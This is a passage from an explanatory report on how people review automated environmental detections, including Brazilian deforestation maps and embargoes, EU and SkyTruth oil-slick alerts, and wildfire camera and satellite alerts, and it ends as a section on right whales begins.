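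INPE also points out that, by 2024, people had contested only 683 of the 6.5 million clearings in the PRODES database, and that it had removed 2.48% of the contested clearings, or about 17. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most landholders had little reason to search the database before banks had to use it, and nobody asks INPE to add a clearing that it missed on their land. INPE changed the date of 43% of the contested clearings and left only 26% unaltered. At least in these cases, the map seldom showed vegetation loss where there was none, but it quite often gave the wrong date.

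### The 2019 dispute

In mid-2019, DETER showed clearing in the Amazon rising steeply during President Jair Bolsonaro's first year in office. In July, Bolsonaro said the figures were false and suggested that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão publicly defended the data, and the government dismissed him in early August.

The environment ministry argued that it needed daily images with finer resolution. It offered no study or other evidence for its doubts about DETER (*Análise de efetividade e custo efetividade*, 2020). Sharper images would certainly have helped enforcement. But coarse images are weak mainly because they miss small clearings, which would be a reason to suspect that DETER was reporting too little deforestation.

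A better criticism would have been that monthly totals can mislead, because trees cut under cloud in March may not appear in the alerts until June, making June look worse than it was. But this delay could not explain a rise that lasted for years. PRODES showed clearing across Brazil increasing between 2018 and 2022. MapBiomas analysts, using sharper images than INPE's, confirmed 7,727 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon in 2019 and 12,468 in 2022.

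MapBiomas is only partly independent of DETER, which is one of its sources. It is a good check on Bolsonaro's accusation, because analysts looking at Planet images would have rejected made-up clearings in DETER's data. It is less useful for finding clearings that DETER missed, although it also draws on a separate Amazon alert system run by Imazon, a Brazilian research institute.

Galvão lost his job despite the open data and published methods, but these made it possible to settle the dispute, because anyone who doubted a clearing could look up its location and compare images of it. Few methane notifications allow this, because a plume disperses within hours, while a clearing stays visible for years. By 2026, INPE's critics mostly objected to how the government used the data.

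### Embargoes without a site visit

IBAMA uses satellite images to find recent clearings and then checks whether the owner had a licence. If not, it can remotely issue an embargo that blocks further production on the land, according to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026). Federal prosecutors also match clearings detected by INPE to the property register to identify possible offenders and prepare civil lawsuits (MPF, 2025).

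The licence check matters more in some states than in others. In Pará, permits overlapped only 1.3% of the area that MapBiomas recorded as cleared between 2019 and 2025, so an official who assumed that a clearing there was illegal would rarely be wrong. In the Cerrado state of Tocantins, the figure was 69%. An agency that embargoed land there based on the image alone would mostly penalise people who had permission, even if every detection was correct.

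MapBiomas found at least one sign of irregularity in 96% of the clearings it published for 2025. MapBiomas does not rule on legality, and this figure is not the share that was illegal. A clearing shows no sign of irregularity only if it has a permit and avoids protected areas, areas already under embargo and the parts of a farm that the owner must leave wild. A legal clearing would be flagged as irregular if its permit were missing from the database.

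Agencies can cover a much larger area from a desk than by visiting sites. By MapBiomas's count, permits or enforcement actions now overlap 65% of the area cleared since 2019, compared with 5% in its first annual report. Enforcement actions alone overlap 42%. More complete permit records probably account for some of the increase, but inspectors could hardly have visited so many sites.

Landholders in Pará took their complaints about the embargoes to the state governor, and the dispute then reached Congress. The senator chairing a hearing in the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, complained that satellite photographs had led to embargoes on more than 4,000 properties. That figure reflects how widely IBAMA uses the method but doesn't measure how often it is wrong. There appears to be no published count of embargoes that IBAMA withdrew because the clearing never happened or the owner had a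 permit, nor any well-documented individual case. IBAMA could answer much of the criticism by publishing such a count.

### When a bank consults the map

Since 1 April 2026, for loans that draw on government-regulated funds, banks have had to use PRODES data to check whether properties larger than four fiscal modules have lost native vegetation since 31 July 2019. A fiscal module is a unit of land whose size varies by municipality. Ten financial institutions had already blocked R$1.8 billion in rural credit after finding alerts on the properties, according to MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual 2025* (2026).

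If the map shows a clearing, the borrower must prove that it was authorised or that the land is being brought into compliance. If PRODES was wrong, the borrower or the bank can submit a technical report, as Nassar explains in an article for Abiove, the vegetable-oil industry's association. A borrower who cannot prove any of this may lose the subsidised interest rate.

Farm groups object that the rule affects people who did nothing illegal. Aiba's *Novas Regras do Crédito Rural com Base no PRODES/INPE* (2026), a notice from a farmers' association in Bahia, warned members that a bank might automatically block credit even for a legal clearing. Brazil's national farm confederation, CNA, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the rule, partly because PRODES does not distinguish legal from illegal clearing (Datagro).

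CNA is right about PRODES, and INPE agrees. INPE's staff explain in *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) that a clearing leaves the database only if the map differs from the satellite image. For example, a farmer in Tocantins who cleared 40 hectares with a permit in 2021 would gain nothing by complaining to INPE, because the map is correct. The farmer would have to take the permit to the bank. Matching permits to clearings, as MapBiomas does, before the bank sees the clearings would spare many such borrowers the trouble.

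The farm lobby also claims that PRODES flags ordinary work such as clearing old pasture, removing an orchard or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. This should be uncommon, because INPE masks out all land it mapped as cleared in earlier years, so its interpreters cannot record a new clearing there. It could still happen where an earlier map mistook a plantation for native vegetation. MapBiomas's analysts reject alerts for similar reasons, so the complaint is plausible, though nobody has shown that such errors are common.

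### How a landholder can object

A Brazilian landholder who contests an alert may have to deal with several organisations, whereas a US operator could contest a methane notification on the same form it used to respond. MapBiomas re-examines an alert when an agency or user gives good reason to doubt it. If no clearing took place, it removes the alert from its map and statistics but keeps the record publicly available under its code number. It also publishes the date of any correction.

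INPE accepts requests for review through an online service. The applicant gives the property's registry number and the identifier of the disputed clearing, and INPE compares its map with the original image. It does not review some categories, including Amazon clearings under 6.25 hectares and older clearings that it mapped late and cannot date precisely. It advises against using these clearings to judge whether a farm complies with the law. If a bank uses them anyway, the landholder has to dispute the decision with the bank.

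Errors also occur at property boundaries, where coarse pixels can make a neighbour's clearing appear to cross the line. INPE advises anyone checking a property to allow for a 60-metre strip inside its boundary. Along one kilometre of fence, that strip covers six hectares, almost as much as the smallest clearing that counts in the Amazon.

INPE may soon have many more requests to handle. Datagro, an agricultural consultancy, counted 5.4 million PRODES detections on rural properties up to October 2025. If owners contested just 1% of them, INPE would have 54,000 to re-examine, about 80 times the number contested by 2024.

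### Proposals to restrict remote embargoes

Correio Braziliense's *PL restringe fiscalizações* (2026) reported that on 20 May 2026 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to ban embargoes based only on satellite images and to require notice before any penalty. In August, the Senate sent the bill to its justice committee, and it will then go to the environment committee. A Senate subcommittee on embargoes has backed a separate bill that would give landholders a hearing first. Ibama replied that remote sensing and precautionary embargoes are legitimate, necessary and proportionate.

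A site visit would add little in most cases. It would confirm that the trees are gone, which the images already show well, but an inspector could not tell from the site whether the owner had a permit. Mistakes about permits, dates and boundaries are more likely, and a landholder with documents can correct them, so the case for a hearing is much stronger than the case for an inspection. A hearing soon after the embargo, with a firm deadline for IBAMA to decide, would protect landholders without giving anyone time to finish clearing.

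The government plans to use embargoes more widely. In early December 2026, a minister said that burned areas of the Amazon would be embargoed so that the forest could recover (Garcia, 2026, *Áreas atingidas por incêndios na Amazônia serão embargadas*). Such an embargo removes the profit from burning forest to make pasture. But fire spreads across property lines far more easily than clearing by chainsaw does, so a satellite image of a burned farm is poor evidence that its owner lit the fire.

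## Oil slicks at sea: passing the analyst's doubt on to the recipient

An oil slick usually spreads out and vanishes within 24 hours, according to Development Seed's *Detecting Hidden Ocean Polluters with Satellite Technology*. Anyone who wants to see it has to get there quickly, which leaves little time for review. The European Maritime Safety Agency's CleanSeaNet service alerts coastal countries even to slicks its analysts are unsure about, and grades each slick by how confident the analysts are. SkyTruth, an American non-profit, publishes whatever its software finds on a public map called Cerulean, and its experts check a slick on request.

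### Why oil looks dark on radar

Both services rely mainly on radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out microwaves at a slant and records what comes back. Wind covers the sea with small ripples, which scatter some of the signal towards the satellite and make open water look grey. Oil flattens the ripples, so most of the signal bounces away and the slick looks dark. The film can be extremely thin. SkyTruth estimates in its *Cerulean* questions and answers that visible slicks average at least a thousandth of a millimetre thick, or one cubic metre of oil per square kilometre.

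Anything else that flattens the sea's ripples looks like an oil slick. Calm water has no ripples, and islands shelter the sea behind them from the wind. Algae can release oily films, heavy rain can damp the ripples, and cold water rising from below can weaken the wind's effect on the surface. *The Use of Ancillary Metocean Data for the Oil Spill Probability Assessment* calls distinguishing slicks from such look-alikes the largest challenge in this kind of detection. Calm weather also causes missed slicks, because a dark slick does not stand out against a dark sea.

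An analyst needs more than the radar image. A thin dark line behind a ship in a steady breeze is very probably a discharge, while a broad patch with blurred edges on a still day probably isn't. But radar cannot distinguish mineral oil from vegetable oil, and some discharges are legal. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) gives the example of a ship releasing water with less than 15 parts per million of oil, more than 50 nautical miles from shore and outside specially protected seas.

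### From image to alert in 20 minutes

EMSA orders radar images of the waters that each country wants to watch. It delivered 8,206 through CleanSeaNet in 2025, according to its *Facts & Figures 2025*. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet Service* says that trained operators examine each image alongside weather and ocean data, mark any possible slick, record its position and size, and judge how likely it is to be oil. They put the detections they are most confident about in Class A.

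The operators also try to identify the polluter. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), and ships appear as bright spots on the radar image. The operators lay the AIS tracks over the image to see which ships passed near the slick, and they can use drift models to trace the oil back to where it was some hours earlier. A bright spot with no AIS signal may be a ship that has switched off its transmitter.

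EMSA then alerts the coastal state. Each alert has a confidence class and a level. The class describes how likely the slick is to be oil. The level also takes account of whether there is a suspect and how much harm the slick could do, according to EMSA material reproduced in eBlue Economy's *EMSA CleanSeaNet detections and feedback data 2015 2021*. Djavidnia explains in *CleanSeaNet 10 years* that EMSA agrees the rules for setting the level with each country, and that its duty officers may phone the country about the most serious slicks.

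In 2021, 93% of CleanSeaNet notifications were available less than 20 minutes after the satellite took the image, according to EMSA (2022). MapBiomas, by contrast, takes at least 30 days to review a clearing. CleanSeaNet probably has too little time for a review like UNEP's, with three successive analysts, so an operator who is unsure has to indicate that in the grade.

As of 2026, people still make the final judgment. Norwegian Computing Center's *Main activities* describes an early automatic classifier that mistook many look-alikes for oil in light wind. Its developers added rules to remove most of them, and a skilled operator verified the slicks that remained. *From Space to Shore* (2025), by the Norwegian satellite company KSAT, describes a similar arrangement in which newer machine-learning software flags possible spills and trained professionals make the final assessment. EMSA only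 began developing an AI tool for analysing pollution events in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). It is less clear how often software points CleanSeaNet's operators to a slick before they spot it.

### What a grade adds to a yes or no

Suppose operators mark 100 dark patches in a month. They are fairly confident about 30, of which 80% (24) are real slicks, and doubtful about the other 70, of which 20% (14) are real. If the operators could only say yes or no, they would have to send either 30 alerts or all 100.

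Suppose one country has a single patrol boat that can check 30 alerts. If the alerts are graded, it can check the ones graded as confident and reach 24 real slicks. If it received all 100 without grades and chose 30 at random, it would reach about 11. Another country flies aircraft over its waters every day and can check all 100 alerts. It would reach all 38 real slicks, but would miss 14 if the operators held back the doubtful alerts. Grades let each country choose its own threshold, since no single threshold suits both.

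This only works if the grades mean the same thing from one day to the next. An EU-funded project on an earlier generation of these services found that differences in how operators read images affected quality (CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*). Recipients also have to understand the grades, since they now do part of the review. EMSA trains them for this, and its *Course Guide CSN training Advanced level* (2026) lists interpreting alert reports among the skills its October 2026 course should teach.

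Recipients may also ignore every alert below the top class, which would turn the grade back into a yes or no. A recent EU law may encourage this. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2005/35/EC* (2024) requires countries to analyse all Class A alerts digitally by July 2030 and to "strive" to verify at least a quarter of them each year. If a country does not verify an alert, it should give a reason. Verification can mean sending a boat, inspecting the ship in port or comparing the image with other data.

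A quarter is a modest target, since EU countries already checked 44% of all CleanSeaNet alerts in 2022 and 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors (2025), the EU's auditing body. But Italy checked 88% of its alerts and Portugal only 2%, so the law could still make a difference in some places. The duty to give reasons may matter more than the target, because EMSA can't learn from an unexplained gap in the record whether its alert was any good.

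The directive also requires the European Commission to publish how many alerts each country received, verified and confirmed. It does not require the Commission to break down those totals by confidence class, although comparing the classes would be the simplest way to find out whether Class A alerts are correct more often than the rest.

### A year of field checks

CleanSeaNet detected 7,513 possible spills in 2023, according to the European Environment Agency's *Oil spills in Europe's seas*. National authorities checked 2,464 of them on site, or 41% of those in countries' exclusive economic zones (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore).

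| What the check found | Number | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | 133 | 5% |
| Another substance | 399 | 16% |
| An unknown feature | 377 | 15% |
| A natural phenomenon | 65 | 3% |
| Nothing | 1,490 | 60% |

The precision, or share of checked alerts that were right, could be almost anywhere from 22% to 97%, rather than the 5% this might suggest. Checks found oil or some other substance in 532 cases and positively identified a look-alike in only 65. The precision is 22% if every unknown feature and every empty patch of sea was a false alarm, and 97% if none of them was.

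Of the 974 checks in which someone saw something, 55% found oil or another substance and 7% found a natural cause. But leaving out the checks that found nothing does not solve the problem, because look-alikes disappear too. A patch of calm water is gone as soon as the wind picks up, and a crew that arrives afterwards will report nothing, just as if a real slick had broken up.

Finding no oil is much stronger evidence of a false alarm if the check was quick, because real slicks disappear over time. Suppose that 60% of alerts are real slicks and that half of the slicks still visible disappear every four hours. An aircraft that arrives after two hours will find oil at 42% of the alerts, while a ship that arrives after eight hours will find it at only 15%, even though the alerts are equally good. If the aircraft finds nothing, the chance that the slick was real falls from 60% to 31%, but if the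 ship finds nothing, it falls only to 53%.

The European Court of Auditors' figures show differences of about this size. Across the EU, countries confirmed pollution for 7% of all 7,731 alerts they received in 2022 and 2023, and for about 16% of the alerts that somebody checked. Among checked alerts, the rate was 43% for Denmark and about 3% for Italy. The auditors cite a Commission assessment that the chance of confirming a slick depends on the time between the image and the check.

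Delay could explain the gap between Denmark and the EU average. It is less likely to explain all of Italy's result, because in the invented example a crew would have to arrive about 17 hours late to confirm only 3%. Italian waters may produce more look-alikes, or Italian crews may require stronger evidence before they record pollution. In an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Nikolaos Milionis, the Court member responsible for the audit, blamed both the technology and the means countries use to check alerts. That seems right, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributes. Confirmation rates by hours of delay would help a great deal. If the rate were still low for checks within an hour or two, false alarms would be the likely reason.

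Better satellites may lower the confirmation rate. Detections rose by more than 58% in 2023, and the European Environment Agency attributes this to sharper images that reveal smaller spills. Small slicks presumably break up sooner, so more will be gone when a ship arrives. EMSA now also uses drones to check alerts, which should help if they are already flying nearby.

### Cerulean publishes first

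SkyTruth launched Cerulean in 2023 for journalists, campaigners and others who have no access to CleanSeaNet's alerts. SkyTruth's chief executive, John Amos, told Oceana UK (2025) that Cerulean's model scans about 1,000 radar images a day, which would take at least a dozen people, but is "not as perfect as a human analyst". The images usually reach the model 6 to 12 hours after the satellite passes, and the results go onto the map within minutes, without anyone reviewing them. Many slicks will have started to disperse by then, so Cerulean is much better suited to documenting pollution than to catching a ship in the act.

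Other models look for the source by comparing the slick's shape and position with ships' AIS tracks and the locations of oil platforms, and they give each candidate a confidence score. Cerulean's AIS data arrive 72 hours late, so a slick appears on the map before any ship is linked to it. Platforms were harder to match than ships until the redesign described in SkyTruth's *Leveling up Cerulean’s Ability To Reveal Stationary Polluters* (2025). If the real polluter was not broadcasting AIS, the highest-scoring candidate may be an innocent ship that happened to pass.

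SkyTruth tells users to treat all sources as potential ones and to verify them before taking legal action. But a vessel's name can reach people who haven't seen this warning, which raises questions of liability. For instance, Skylight, another ship-monitoring platform, alerts its users when Cerulean links a vessel to a slick.

Since October 2025, users have been able to request a review within the map. SkyTruth promises an answer within two weeks (*Verified Slicks*, 2025). An expert looks at the radar image again, along with wind and ship traffic, and judges the slick and its suspected source separately. Confirmed slicks get a blue tick, doubtful ones keep a flag, and false ones disappear from the default map. Sources that the expert rules out stay visible, labelled as unlikely to be responsible. This makes the correction public but leaves a cleared ship's name beside the slick.

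In the same announcement, a SkyTruth engineer overstates what a review can do by saying that it can eliminate "any doubt" about a detection. SkyTruth's own questions and answers say that radar alone cannot definitively identify oil, and the expert mostly works from the same radar image as the model. A blue tick means that an experienced person thinks the patch is oil. Most of Cerulean's detections get less scrutiny than that, but the tick doesn't mean that anyone has checked the patch at sea.

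SkyTruth has tried several ways of reducing false alarms, including training the model on look-alikes and considering a slick's distance from shipping lanes and platforms (Raphael, Schatz and Avery, 2023, *Improving the accuracy of SAR-based oil slick detection*). Using location probably improves precision. But if the software was already more likely to flag dark patches near ships' routes, a nearby ship is weaker evidence that a flagged patch is oil.

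No published accuracy figure shows how well any of this works. SkyTruth says users should expect false positives and the final accuracy is "to be determined". Its analysts confirmed 170 slicks for Greenpeace in the Bulgarian part of the Black Sea, but SkyTruth does not say how many detections they started with, so precision can't be calculated. The new reviews won't provide a reliable figure either, because people will mostly ask about slicks that interest them. If SkyTruth's experts reviewed 200 detections chosen at random, it could estimate the share they accept to within about seven percentage points. Measuring what Cerulean misses would take a separate search of unflagged images.

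## Wildfire smoke: review when minutes count

A wildfire gets harder to stop the longer it burns, so a check that is quick enough for methane or forest clearing may be too slow for smoke. ALERTCalifornia, a camera network run by the University of California San Diego, sends alerts about possible fires to dispatch centres at Cal Fire, the state fire agency, where staff check them. Pano AI, a San Francisco company, has its own analysts check detections before it alerts fire agencies. Analysts at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, spent more than two decades correcting a satellite fire map, the Hazard Mapping System, by deleting false detections and adding fires the software had missed. NOAA ended the practice in April 2026.

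### How cameras find smoke

ALERTCalifornia's cameras stand on peaks, towers and rooftops. Each one turns full circle about every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn, according to *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection* (Burke, 2026). Software looks for changes in the view and draws a box around anything that resembles smoke. The cameras also work at night, using near-infrared light.

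Smoke from a new fire usually rises from one spot while its top drifts with the wind, so an analyst can rule out many look-alikes by comparing a few successive images. Dust behind a truck moves along the road, and fog tends to fill a whole valley. Low sun lights up haze and causes glare in the lens, but the effect changes as the sun moves. Steam is harder to rule out because it also rises from a fixed point. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that the developers of ALERTCalifornia's software had to teach it to ignore steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields in Sonoma County. Some real smoke, such as smoke from a planned burn, needs no response.

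One camera shows the direction of the smoke but gives only a rough idea of its distance. If two cameras see the smoke, the fire is where their lines of sight cross. A one-degree error moves a line of sight by about a mile at a distance of 60 miles, which is how far the cameras can see on a clear day. Small fires have to be much closer to be detected. EPRI's *Smoke Detection Cameras*, from a research institute for electric utilities, puts the typical distance for accurately detecting a fire three feet across at about 300 yards. More distant fires have to be larger, and a camera may not see a fire at the bottom of a canyon until its smoke clears the ridge.

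### Dispatchers who check the alerts themselves

Each alert reaches Cal Fire with an estimated location and a percentage for the software's certainty, according to ALERTCalifornia. Dispatchers see a red box on the image, and one told KESQ, a local television station, that it "needs a second set of eyes". A trained officer then looks at the camera feed, decides whether it shows a fire and, if so, sends crews (Government Technology). Cal Fire's Phillip SeLegue told the Santa Barbara Independent that trained staff review every alert.

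This arrangement saves time because the people who check an alert can also dispatch an engine. At 2:33 am on 6 July 2025, a camera flagged an unreported fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. The Grass Valley command centre verified the fire and sent engines, and crews put it out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square.

Checking a camera can also replace a slower check in person. In Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*, ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, says that fire agencies used to learn of most fires from a 911 call and then had to send a battalion to check whether the fire was real. If a camera is nearby, a dispatcher can use it to check 911 reports as well as the software's alerts.

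In 2024, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction, 636 of them before anyone had called 911. That is 38% of the fires the cameras detected but only 8% of all fires. Cal Fire's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* gives a more recent figure of 3,600 detected fires, more than half of them detected before a 911 report. The page gives no year, but SeLegue dates the figures to 2025 in an article by the camera maker Axis Communications. If 2025 had about as many fires as 2024, the cameras detected nearly half of them, and about a quarter before the first 911 call. The network grew only modestly, so most of the increase probably came from better software, a busier fire year or a change in how Cal Fire counts.

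ALERTCalifornia processes more than 7 million images a day, so even very accurate software would need checking. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, it would raise about 70 false alarms a day, compared with about ten real fires at the 2025 rate. That averages three or four a day for each of the 21 command centres, but they would not arrive evenly. A dust storm could produce dozens in one afternoon, perhaps in the same dry wind that spreads fires.

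Dispatchers' decisions also help train the software. ALERTCalifornia's Brian Norton told CBS News in 2023 that when a person marks an apparent plume as dust, the software becomes less likely to report something similar. As with methane, a wrong correction would train it to miss real events.

### Analysts who check before the fire agency hears

One afternoon in March 2026, a Pano AI camera picked up what looked like smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. The company's analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forestry agency and its largest electric utility, Arizona Public Service. Firefighters held the Diamond Fire to seven acres, according to *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026).

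Pano's analysts work around the clock and review time-lapse footage as well as single images. They also separate smoke that can wait from fires that need several agencies at once (FireRescue1). Once they confirm a fire, Pano notifies all the agencies and utilities involved at the same time by text or email (Pano AI, *Pano Rapid Detect*). Small fire departments therefore don't have to watch screens all night, and an analyst who does nothing else will probably get better at recognising fog than a dispatcher who also answers emergency calls. But someone at the fire agency still has to read the message and decide what to send, and a second check of the camera at that point would delay the response further.

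In a 2021 EPRI pilot, Pano's false-positive rate fell as its models learned, and locating smoke with several cameras helped analysts judge how close it was to power lines. Pano charges about $50,000 a year per camera, including the analysts. At that price, the 126 cameras that the utility Xcel Energy has installed in Colorado would cost about $6.3 million a year.

Arizona Public Service has given two estimates of how much time the cameras save. One of its meteorologists told Pineda and Peterson that alerts arrive about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average, while its forestry director told Scientific American that Pano sometimes beats callers by 10 to 25 minutes. Both could be true, because a few remote fires that nobody reports for hours would raise the average a lot. ALERTCalifornia's best case was two and a half hours. It also matters whether the utility's average includes fires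 that callers reported first. A median that included those fires as negative lead times would be more informative.

Neither Pano nor Cal Fire appears to have published how long a review typically takes, though Climate Central reports that Pano's analysts often alert agencies "within minutes". NASA's analysts may spend 10 minutes rejecting one false methane plume. A fire reviewer who took that long could use up all of a 10-minute lead.

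### The fires that nobody counts

Neither network appears to publish how many false alarms it has per camera or per day. Driscoll says human checks keep the risk of false positives low. That is plausible, but it concerns alerts that people have already screened, so it doesn't show how many detections reviewers have to dismiss. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the non-profit research group RAND, told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms can waste time and attention.

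Public accounts of the 2025 and 2026 fire seasons describe many early detections, but none names a fire that software flagged and a reviewer wrongly dismissed. Such cases may be rare, or agencies may have little reason to publicise them. The best-documented limits of camera detection apply to whole types of fire. When the Los Angeles fires began in January 2025, residents phoned almost at once, so cameras could add little warning. Hurricane-force winds then spread the flames so quickly that early detection was of limited use. Large areas of Arizona still have no cameras.

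A fire that a dispatcher wrongly dismisses will often keep growing until someone calls 911. Cal Fire could therefore measure its reviewers' misses fairly easily by searching its records for 911 reports that came within an hour or two of a dismissed alert at the same place. This search would not find fires that burned out unnoticed, but those did little harm. Methane analysts have no such second source, because the gas is invisible and nobody calls to report it.

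Even in 2024, callers or other sources reported most of the fires that cameras picked up before the software detected them. These reports offer some protection against the automation bias seen in the flight experiment, because a dispatcher who stops scanning the camera feeds will still hear about most fires near towns. Remote fires at night have no such backup, and those are the fires for which agencies value the cameras most.

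### Is a three-minute check worth it?

In an invented example, a fire agency receives 100 alerts in a month, 10 of them for real fires. Sending a crew to a false alarm costs $2,000. A reviewer takes three minutes per alert and, like the invented analyst in the first section, misjudges 5% of real events and 5% of false ones. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fire, a crew reaches it 20 minutes late, after someone phones to report it.

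Sending crews to every alert wastes $180,000 on the 90 false alarms. Checking first cuts that to $9,000, because only four or five false alarms get through. But on average, it also delays the response to 9.5 fires by three minutes and to 0.5 fires by 20 minutes, a total of 38.5 minutes. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much each minute of delay costs. If each extra minute raises the chance that a fire escapes the first crews by 0.2 percentage points, and an escaped fire costs $5 million, a minute of delay costs $10,000, though on a damp day it might cost only $100.

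The agency could also send a crew immediately and check the alert while the crew is driving. Review would then delay the response only when the analyst wrongly dismisses a real fire, and that delay would be 20 minutes. Suppose turning a crew back after three minutes costs $200.

| Cost of one minute's delay | Send crews to every alert | Check, then send | Send, and check on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
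| $100 | $180,000 | $13,000 | $27,000 |
| $1,000 | $180,000 | $48,000 | $36,000 |
| $10,000 | $180,000 | $394,000 | $126,000 |

Checking an alert before sending crews is cheapest when each minute of delay costs less than about $600. Above that, it is cheaper to send crews and check the alert while they are on the way. Sending crews without any check is cheapest only if a minute of delay costs more than about $15,000. An agency could therefore reasonably use different rules on different days.

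The result also depends on the software's precision. If the same 10 fires came with one false alarm instead of 90, checking first would save only $1,900 and would be worthwhile only if a minute of delay cost less than about $50. So checking first becomes less worthwhile as precision improves, even if the reviewer is just as good. An agency that knew its software's certainty scores were accurate could send an engine immediately to high-scoring alerts and check the rest first.

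The example treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but a crew sent out on a windy day because dust was mistaken for smoke may be unavailable for a real fire. In extreme wind, a fire may also move too fast for the first crews to stop. Getting them there three minutes sooner may then achieve little, although it could still help people evacuate.

### Analysts who also searched

NOAA's Hazard Mapping System began operating in 2002. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues describe how it worked in its early years in *The Hazard Mapping System (HMS)*. Software searched satellite images for unusually hot pixels, and NOAA released these detections at once for users who needed speed and could accept more false alarms. An analyst then inspected all the available images, deleted detections that looked false and added fires the software had missed.

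The second task let analysts find events the software had missed, as UNEP's analysts do when they search the methane map themselves. In the first section's invented example, a reviewer who could only accept or reject detections lowered recall from 80% to 76%. If that reviewer also searched the images and found 30% of the events the software had missed, recall would rise to 82%.

To find fires the software missed, an analyst needs evidence that the software lacks or doesn't use. At NOAA, much of that evidence was smoke. The software detected fires mainly by their heat in infrared images, where ground heated by the summer sun can hide a fire. An analyst watching a loop of visible-light images could see a smoke plume with no hot pixel beneath it and mark a fire at its source. Repeated images also helped analysts find fires when gaps opened in the clouds.

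Analysts needed different knowledge to delete false fires. NOAA's *Hazard Mapping System Fire and Smoke Product* lists fresh burn scars, sandy soil, solar panels, metal roofs, gas flares and steel mills among the causes of false detections. The map can also show a large fire spreading where it has not, because when a satellite views a tall column of hot smoke from the side, the heat appears to come from ground beyond the fire.

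All this took one to three hours on average. Unreviewed data from NOAA's geostationary satellites can be ready 15 to 30 minutes after an observation of the contiguous United States. The reviewed map was therefore of little use for sending the first fire engine, and NOAA tells users not to make tactical decisions, such as ordering an evacuation, without other evidence. The map suited people who track smoke and air quality, who need a complete map more than a fast one.

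### NOAA ends the manual check

On 6 February 2026, NOAA proposed to stop routinely verifying fire detections by hand, citing improvements in its satellite products (*30 Day Comment Period Open for Modification to Hazard Mapping System* (2026)). Comments closed on 11 March. The next day, NOAA's *Modification to Hazard Mapping System (HMS) Fire Point Analysis* (2026) confirmed that routine manual verification would end on 15 April and gave the same estimate of the effects. The one-day gap left very little time for comments to influence the decision.

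NOAA expects the change to reduce the number of fire pixels by about 5%. False alarms, which it says are typically below 1%, will stay on the map. These figures suggest that analysts had mostly helped by finding fires that automatic detection missed. If the reviewed map had 1,000 fire pixels on a given day, the automatic one would have about 950, fewer than ten of them false. Analysts would have had to add up to about 60 pixels to produce the reviewed map, or roughly six for each one they deleted.

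Losing 5% of pixels could mean losing a much larger share of fires. Suppose one huge fire fills 900 of the 1,000 pixels and 100 small fires fill one each. If the missing 50 pixels all belong to small fires, half of the small fires disappear from the map. NOAA says the omissions will be most noticeable locally, especially for low-intensity fires and those under cloud or smoke, which are the ones an analyst could find from a plume.

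Dropping the check makes sense for false alarms, because there were so few. The case is weaker for missed fires, and the notices do not estimate how many fires, as opposed to pixels, the map will lose. An earlier NOAA study, *Validation analyses of an operational fire monitoring product* (Schroeder, Ruminski and colleagues, 2008), compared samples of the system's automated and analyst-made detections with much sharper satellite images to estimate both false and missed fires. A similar comparison now would show how many fires the map has lost.

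NOAA still publishes written accounts of smoke, including one for the day after the change was due (NOAA's *Descriptive Text Narrative for Smoke/Dust Observed in Satellite Imagery* (2026)). In late August, NOAA was still telling users on its product page that the system normally removes industrial heat sources and that analysts try to correct misplaced fire pixels. Users who relied on that page could reasonably believe that a person had checked the fire points.

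### Newer satellite alerts

Satellite fire detection has improved. When Koltunov (2012) tested an older NOAA algorithm in the western United States, about 75% or more of its fire pixels matched recorded wildfires, and it found a few fires before anyone had reported them. Some of the remaining pixels may have been real fires that were missing from the records. NOAA's newer Next Generation Fire System was still experimental when it entered a second evaluation in May 2025 (Baker, 2025). By 2026, NOAA had opened a trial version of a public fire map and planned to replace the older algorithm with the new system in a product that supports air-quality forecasts (Pavolonis, 2026).

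With less checking at NOAA, users have to do more of it. A NASA training course (2026) explains how to do this with detections from MODIS, an older satellite instrument that grades each fire pixel as low, nominal or high confidence. Users can discard the low-confidence pixels if they must avoid false alarms, or keep them if they must not miss a fire. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service says in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) that AI can help sort satellite data "to separate noise from reality", while fire officials still direct the response.

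Watch Duty, a non-profit that sends fire information to the public and first responders, has people validate what it publishes. It used the Next Generation Fire System during the Morrill Fire, which began on 12 March 2026 and became the largest in Nebraska's history. Liam Winstead, who manages Watch Duty's intelligence and mapping, said in a NOAA article (2026) that the system often provides their first, and sometimes only, signal of a new fire, and that this signal often arrives before firefighters are dispatched.

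When Watch Duty's staff have no camera or caller to check a satellite detection against, they can wait for the next image, which NOAA's geostationary satellites provide every five minutes over the contiguous United States. That should rule out a brief glint of sunlight, but not a steel mill, which will look just as hot in the next image.

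## Whale detections that slow ships: a review process tested against full recordings

North Atlantic right whales spend much of their time at or near the surface, where ships can hit them (NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales* (2026)). About 380 remained in December 2025, according to an update to NOAA Fisheries' *Help Endangered Whales* (2021). The population has since fallen after several years of growth (Associated Press' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* (2026)).

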